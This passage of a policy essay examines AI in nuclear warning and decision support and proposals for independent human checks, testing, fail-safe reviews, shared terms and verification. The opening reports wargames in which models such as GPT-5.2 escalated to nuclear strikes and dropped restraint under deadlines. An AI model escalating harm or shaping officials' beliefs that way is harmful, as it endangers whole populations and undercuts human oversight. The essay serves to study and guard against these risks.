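The forecasts are the weak point because they are as hard to test as any other prediction of nuclear intent. Peters's 12 per cent might really be 3 or 30. Yet 12 per cent would look reassuring beside an option with a 40 per cent risk, much as 100,000 deaths looked low beside two million.

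Payne's models also had trouble predicting each other's moves under pressure. In the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly failed to carry out its threats, but GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes. The game shows that a model can learn an opponent's habits and then fail to predict a change in them, though it is weak evidence of how well an AI would predict Chinese leaders.

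Giving leaders more options would not necessarily make them more restrained. Peters would also use AI to look for nuclear strikes that could end a war without provoking a larger exchange. Keay and Peters (2025) accept in *Learning to Love the Bomb?* that any conclusions about limited nuclear war are provisional because nobody has fought one. If a model rated a nuclear strike as "safe" with high confidence, leaders could become more willing to try it.

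Researchers could test the forecasts by recording in advance how models and human analysts predict governments will react to real exercises, sanctions and conventional strikes. Success would not prove that a model could predict a nuclear response, but if a model did no better than the analysts, there would be little reason to include its forecasts in the briefing.

To test the lists, planners could draft options for the same imaginary crises with and without AI. Former officials would choose from the lists without knowing which ones AI had helped draft. Peters would have good evidence if the AI-assisted lists contained more workable ways to avoid nuclear use and the officials chose them more often, without ignoring real attacks. The planners should also repeat each request with a deadline. If the peaceful options disappeared when time was short, as GPT-5.2's restraint did, the president would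 lose them in the kind of crisis where they mattered most.

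## Proposals to extend human control to warning and decision support

Governments have plenty of advice on closing the gap in the launch-control pledges, but no agreed rules. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in *Advancing governance at the nexus* (March 2025) that "no dedicated governance framework" existed for AI in nuclear systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) was still calling for agreements that turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards". Shanahan (2026) argued in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* that such safeguards matter because the worst risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", even if it never has authority over a weapon.

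The proposals would require eight different things:

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Who could verify it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium on AI in some tasks | Any AI error in those tasks | Domestic inspectors; rivals hardly at all | Loss of AI's benefits there, possibly including fewer false alarms |
| Limits by function | Software that picks targets or triggers a launch | Domestic inspectors; rivals only through what a state discloses | Slower planning |
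| Human check on separate data | Officers accept an error because they can see nothing else | Domestic inspectors, by staging false alarms | Staff, data links and perhaps a minute |
| Testing before use | Software that fails in unfamiliar conditions | The state's own testers | Money and delay |
| Training with staged failures | Officers who trust the software too much or too little | Trainers, who can count the errors caught | Crew time, and the risk that a staged alarm gets into the live system |
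| Fail-safe reviews | Faults that no single office is responsible for | Independent reviewers with security clearances | Little money, but awkward findings |
| Shared definitions | Pledges that each state reads differently | Anyone, if the text is public | Diplomats' time, and the risk of settling on a weak definition |
| Exchange of launch and warning data | A harmless launch that looks like an attack | The state that receives the data | Some disclosure of what sensors can see |

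### Bans and limits on what AI may do

The broadest proposal came from Nobel laureates and other experts who met at the Vatican in July 2026. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control and launch nuclear weapons. Because no government will describe its own software as reckless, that wording would make the treaty easier to sign but much harder to apply.

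The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* proposes something closer to a moratorium, in which states would publicly commit not to add AI to nuclear command systems unless it is "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to install the software. But the framework sets no threshold for any of the three criteria, so a general could call a system reliable after a year without a false alarm.

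A temporary ban would have been easiest a few years ago. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of about 30 officials and specialists. They thought much of the American system was too old to run AI, which gave the government time to decide where to allow it. That time may be running out. Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, though he did not say in that statement whether this included missile warning.

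The workshop recommended keeping AI out of the most sensitive components, such as launch authority. Surprisingly, its participants listed early warning among the low-stakes uses, at least for the older rule-based software that now combines warning data. But the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 reached American officers through old-fashioned computers, so a use isn't low-stakes just because its technology is simple.

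Kimball (2026), who runs the Arms Control Association, proposes more specific limits in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. He wants AI that assists early warning to be "physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority" and would bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets, either for war plans or during a nuclear war.

Physical disconnection is well worth doing because it would stop a software fault from firing a missile. It would not address the critics' main worry, because a person could still read a false alarm on one system and act on it by giving an order on another.

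The limit on targeting does cover the advice a leader receives. Some laboratory evidence also supports it, since people seem to cope worst with a machine's failure when the machine has been choosing for them. However, planners would lose any help AI could give them in finding less destructive options. A compromise would let AI suggest options in peacetime, when planners have months to check them, but bar it from adding or ranking options during an alarm. The workshop participants were similarly less worried about AI output that people could check without a deadline.

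In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a later SIPRI report, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) consider blanket bans on capabilities unlikely because states want the military advantage. They suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable first step, though it might have to include any drone able to carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Governments would give up little, since no state is thought to operate an autonomous nuclear weapon system yet, but the ban would not restrict the use of AI in early warning or decision support.

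### A check that bypasses the software

Letting officers look at data that the software has not processed can give some protection against a false warning without banning anything. The European Leadership Network's framework comes close to this by recommending "alternative systems running in parallel" and "fallback procedures for manual intervention", though mainly to guard against a breakdown. The manual procedures are probably more useful against a false alarm, because a second AI system trained on similar data could make the same mistake.

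The best evidence for such a check is the American record of 1979 and 1980, when officers exposed false attacks by consulting the sensors directly. A clause that extended a launch-control pledge to threat assessment could build on that experience:

> Before anyone tells the head of state that a nuclear attack is confirmed, an officer will examine readings from two kinds of sensor. The officer must not have seen the warning software's conclusion, and the readings must not have passed through that software. A warning is confirmed only if the officer and the software both detect an attack. If their conclusions differ, or if there is no time for the check, whoever briefs the head of state will call the warning unconfirmed and explain why.

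"Warning software" here means any program that merges data from several sensors or assesses whether those data show an attack. The clause deliberately doesn't mention AI, so that governments would not have to agree on what AI is and the check would also catch faults in older programs.

Suppose the software announces, one minute after a supposed launch, that 30 missiles are on their way, with 94 per cent confidence. The Biden-Xi wording would let a president order a strike on that figure alone, and the Western wording might count an officer's glance at the screen as human control. The sample clause would work differently depending on what had caused the alert:

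| Cause of the alert | What the officer finds | What the president hears |
|---|---|---|
| A test scenario in the software, as in 1979 | No missiles on the satellite's own display | Probably nothing, or within minutes that the alarm looks false |
| Sunlight on clouds | Bright spots on the satellite display, but nothing on radar when missiles should appear, at about minute 10 | Unconfirmed, then probably false |
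| A real attack with land-based missiles | Missiles on both kinds of sensor soon after minute 10 | Unconfirmed, then confirmed at about minute 11 |
| A real attack from a submarine nearby | Perhaps no radar detection before minute 8 | Possibly still unconfirmed when the last chance to save the silo-based missiles passes |

For a land-based attack, the president would have about 12 minutes left after confirmation instead of 13. A submarine attack is the hard case. The president could still launch on an unconfirmed warning, but the clause would require an adviser to say that the warning was unconfirmed, which might well change the decision. The clause is meant to have that effect when the warning is false, but it would be a real drawback if the attack were genuine.

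The officer will make mistakes too, as the crew of the Vincennes did despite having accurate readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers using the separate data mistake 5 per cent of false alarms for attacks and miss 5 per cent of real attacks. The clause would then keep 95 of every 100 false alarms from reaching the president as confirmed, but it would also label as unconfirmed five of every 100 real attacks that the software had detected. This seems a good trade-off, since nearly every alarm is false and the president would still hear about those five attacks.

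Staffing would cost little. Filling one post around the clock takes roughly five people, so adding a post at each of three headquarters would require about 15 more officers. Separate data links would cost more, but the United States is already spending at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years to modernise its nuclear forces.

The sample clause has two large gaps. It does not cover the options a president chooses from. It also does not cover strategic warning, because sensors cannot detect an intention. Intelligence reports that predict a nuclear attack would need a companion rule. The case of the Chinese ship suggests one that would require such reports to disclose any use of AI and list the original evidence.

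### Testing the software and the officers

The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment, by a policy fellow, proposes that the Pentagon assess AI according to its use. Software that models how warheads age would face lighter scrutiny than software that supports early warning. Testers would measure how often a language model invents facts when given data like those it would see in service, some of them classified. Public hallucination tests are a poor substitute because a model can do well on general knowledge and badly on intercepted radio traffic.

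The memo assigns these assessments to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and Strategic Command. Strategic Command knows best how its officers work, but it would be assessing software it wanted to use. The memo would also add the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the American arsenal. This would bring more AI expertise to the council, though neither body is independent of the Pentagon.

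Rare failures take a long time to rule out. If a system gives one false alarm every ten years on average, its chance of giving none in 30 years is *e*^(−3), or about 5 per cent. Testers would therefore need about 30 years without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was no worse than one in ten years. They could replay 30 years of recorded sensor data in much less time, but the older recordings would come from satellites that are no longer in use. Shanahan argued in 2025 that no simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis, so exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient. He concluded that nuclear AI is an especially strong case for the precautionary principle, under which a system should not be installed just because no one has proved it dangerous.

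Testers can measure the officers' performance much faster than the software's. In its framework, the European Leadership Network asks states whether they have "measurable indicators" that reveal overreliance on new technology. Staged false alarms could provide one. Officers who catch 90 per cent of false alarms have less than a 5 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row, so if a warning centre's crews did this, its commander could be reasonably confident that they catch at least 90 per cent under exercise conditions. At one staged alarm a week, the test would take about seven months. Showing that they catch at least 99 per cent would take 299 in a row, or almost six years.

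Commanders would also have to simulate realistic attacks and count how often crews reject the software's correct warnings. Otherwise, a crew could get a perfect score by dismissing every alarm.

The framework recommends awareness campaigns, courses on bias, "hands-on simulation exercises" and regular proficiency tests. In the experiments with students and civilians, seeing a machine fail once seemed to help people more than hearing about automation bias, so a government short of money should fund exercises before awareness campaigns. Trainers would need a computer with no connection to the live displays, which NORAD requested before the 1979 alarm but did not get.

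### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review examines an entire nuclear system for ways it could lead to a launch that nobody with authority intended. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams describes these as "comprehensive, independent periodic reviews" and calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new generation of them that takes account of AI. She doubts that reviewers can still assume, as earlier ones could, either that systems behave largely as designed or that testers can adequately validate them. She adds that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

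Reviews are well suited to finding faults that cross office boundaries. One team might install software that filters missile tracks while another adds software that merges intelligence with sensor data, and both might pass their own tests. Only someone who looked at the two together would notice that officers no longer had any unfiltered data. Similarly, in June 1980 NORAD could not see the false numbers it was sending to other command posts.

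Su and colleagues cite a 2022 American review as a precedent and recommend that later reviews cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. The Vatican declaration says that nuclear states "must engage in fail-safe reviews". A review gives away no military capability and needs no agreement with a rival, so it is probably the easiest of the eight proposals for a suspicious government to accept.

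The review proposal may also be the easiest to ignore. The European Leadership Network's framework sensibly includes a question about how a state acts on the findings of its previous reviews. Reviewers might recommend separate data links and fail to get them funded. Outsiders would rarely learn of this, since the findings would be secret. A government could publish how many recommendations it had received and how many it had carried out without revealing what they were.

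### Common terms and shared warnings

Nuclear-armed states have different definitions of the system they would be regulating. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term for nuclear command, control and communications refers mainly to software and applications, while the American term also includes the infrastructure for planning, decision-making and directing forces. In talks on autonomous conventional weapons, the United States prefers the term human "judgment" to human "control", and Russia rejects discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement".

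Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI they find destabilising and discuss human control of each function separately. A UN study could collect their views. Participants in the 2025 workshop also wanted talks to begin with shared terminology and confidence-building measures. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, so they can agree on terminology, although the glossary had no obvious effect on their forces. There is little evidence that common definitions directly prevent accidents, but they would stop a state from satisfying a pledge by quietly choosing the loosest meaning of "control".

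Sharing information about launches addresses false alarms more directly. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. At the end of 1999, when both governments feared that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium, Russian and American officers spent a few weeks in Colorado watching American warning data together. The two governments then agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

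A permanent centre could have helped in a case like the Norwegian rocket of 1995, if the information had reached the radar crew. Norway had sent a notice before that launch, so getting the information to the crew matters as much as disclosing it. Su and colleagues would begin by improving the existing crisis hotlines. The European Leadership Network's framework recommends digital signatures and other protections against forged data. A shared warning feed would need these protections, because anyone who could forge its contents could invent an attack or conceal one.

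States could also tell each other which harmless events have caused their false alarms. If a new kind of reflection triggered a false missile warning from one country's satellites, a rival could add that reflection to the training data for its own software. But sharing this information would reveal a weakness in the first country's sensors, so that country might prefer to wait until it had fixed the problem.

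### Rules that rivals cannot inspect

The most serious objection to limits on warning software is that outsiders cannot verify them. Kimball argues that a freeze on launchers would be fairly easy to verify because satellites can photograph missile silos. This method would not work for software. Even if a state let foreign inspectors read its code, which is hard to imagine, engineers could change it after the inspection.

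This objection is weaker against a check on false alarms than against a limit on weapons. A country that secretly builds extra missiles gains an advantage over a rival that keeps its promise, but one that secretly skips the check in the sample clause mostly increases its own risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. It therefore has a reason to comply whatever its rival does, and to adopt the check even without a treaty.

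But skipping the check saves time, and a government that plans to fire its silo-based missiles before they are hit might value that minute more than the protection the check provides. The argument from self-interest is therefore weakest for states that rely on launching quickly, and these are the states whose mistakes their rivals have most reason to fear.

Rivals can still verify some of the practices surrounding the software. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI and that independent auditors check whether they follow best practice. In his July speech, he suggested that a standing group of government experts receive the reports. The United States has auditors who could conduct such audits, since the GAO examined NORAD's warning system in the 1980s. Russia, China and North Korea have no comparable body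 that could publicly contradict the armed forces.

Su and colleagues also recommend rules about behaviour, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Other countries can often see behaviour, and bombers taking off after a false alarm are much easier to observe than the program that caused the alarm. A state could also invite foreign officers to watch its crews handle a staged false alarm in a replica command centre. The officers would learn that the procedure existed and that crews could follow it, but not whether the real centre used it.

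Another objection is that broad wording would forbid useful tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, identifies opportunities for AI in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance. A ban on all AI in nuclear command systems could prevent a technician from using software to predict when a cooling pump will fail. Su and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses, as a possible model. The sample clause instead avoids the problem by restricting what an officer may call confirmed while leaving the choice of software open.

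By contrast, officials from some governments without nuclear weapons have worried in private meetings, according to Su and colleagues, that a promise of human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. That concern led the United States to leave the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons out of the 2023 political declaration on military AI, for which it was seeking support. These governments are right that a careful human can also start a nuclear war. But they would lose little by adding a sentence that says so, and leaving human control out of the declaration did not make nuclear use any less likely.

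Supporters of AI could also argue that restrictions would deprive leaders of accurate warning. This is a good argument against a complete ban, which would rule out software that might greatly reduce false alarms. It is a weaker argument against requiring a separate check, because the president would still receive the software's warning.

If the aim is to give leaders more time, governments should also compare AI with the alternatives. The 2025 workshop recommended doing this before installing AI, since changes in doctrine or organisation might achieve as much with less risk. The Vatican declaration and Kimball both call for states to move away from prompt retaliation. AI might speed up an assessment by a couple of minutes, but a president who did not plan to fire the silo-based missiles before impact would not face the deadline at minute 23 at all. In a real attack, that president would lose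 many of those missiles and have to rely on submarines. Su and colleagues find that states are holding on to their quick-launch postures more firmly, so this change would be harder to achieve than adopting AI, though it would gain more time.

### Where talks stood in late 2026

Official language moved slightly in the critics' favour in 2026. For the NPT review conference that spring, Russia reported that it gives human judgment "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". Kimball quotes this report and an American one that promises a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions, which repeats the stricter phrase from the 2022 US review. Russia's statement could be very broad, since the "field of nuclear weapons" could include warning, but it describes Russian practice without saying which steps a person controls. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's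 missile forces had called replacing humans in the launch decision "currently impractical", which does not rule it out for the future.

The conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired in February. In September, Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had since failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear matters. He urged Trump and Xi to open talks on nuclear risks and AI at their summit in Washington that month, and Shanahan hoped the two leaders would start turning the Biden-Xi principle into concrete measures.

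As of November, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) still described nuclear-armed states as investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, had begun looking for measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. It thinks agreements on AI in nuclear systems may have better prospects than other AI or nuclear agreements. That is plausible, because neither side would have to give up a weapon, though the same was true of the warning centre in Moscow. The Arms Control Association's magazine reported on 1 November that the nuclear-weapon states were consulting one another.

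Within the United States, policy mainly favours faster adoption of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that orders the Pentagon to speed up its use of advanced AI while keeping it controllable and accountable. It set a 90-day deadline for the Pentagon to revise its policy directive on autonomous weapons. Because that directive concerns weapons, even a strict update might not apply to software that only interprets a warning.

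Detailed safeguards may therefore come from outside government first. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are jointly developing a menu of them. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot", which fairly describes most of those above. The partners plan to test their proposals in tabletop exercises for the American system, then ask specialists on other nuclear-armed states whether the same safeguards would work there.
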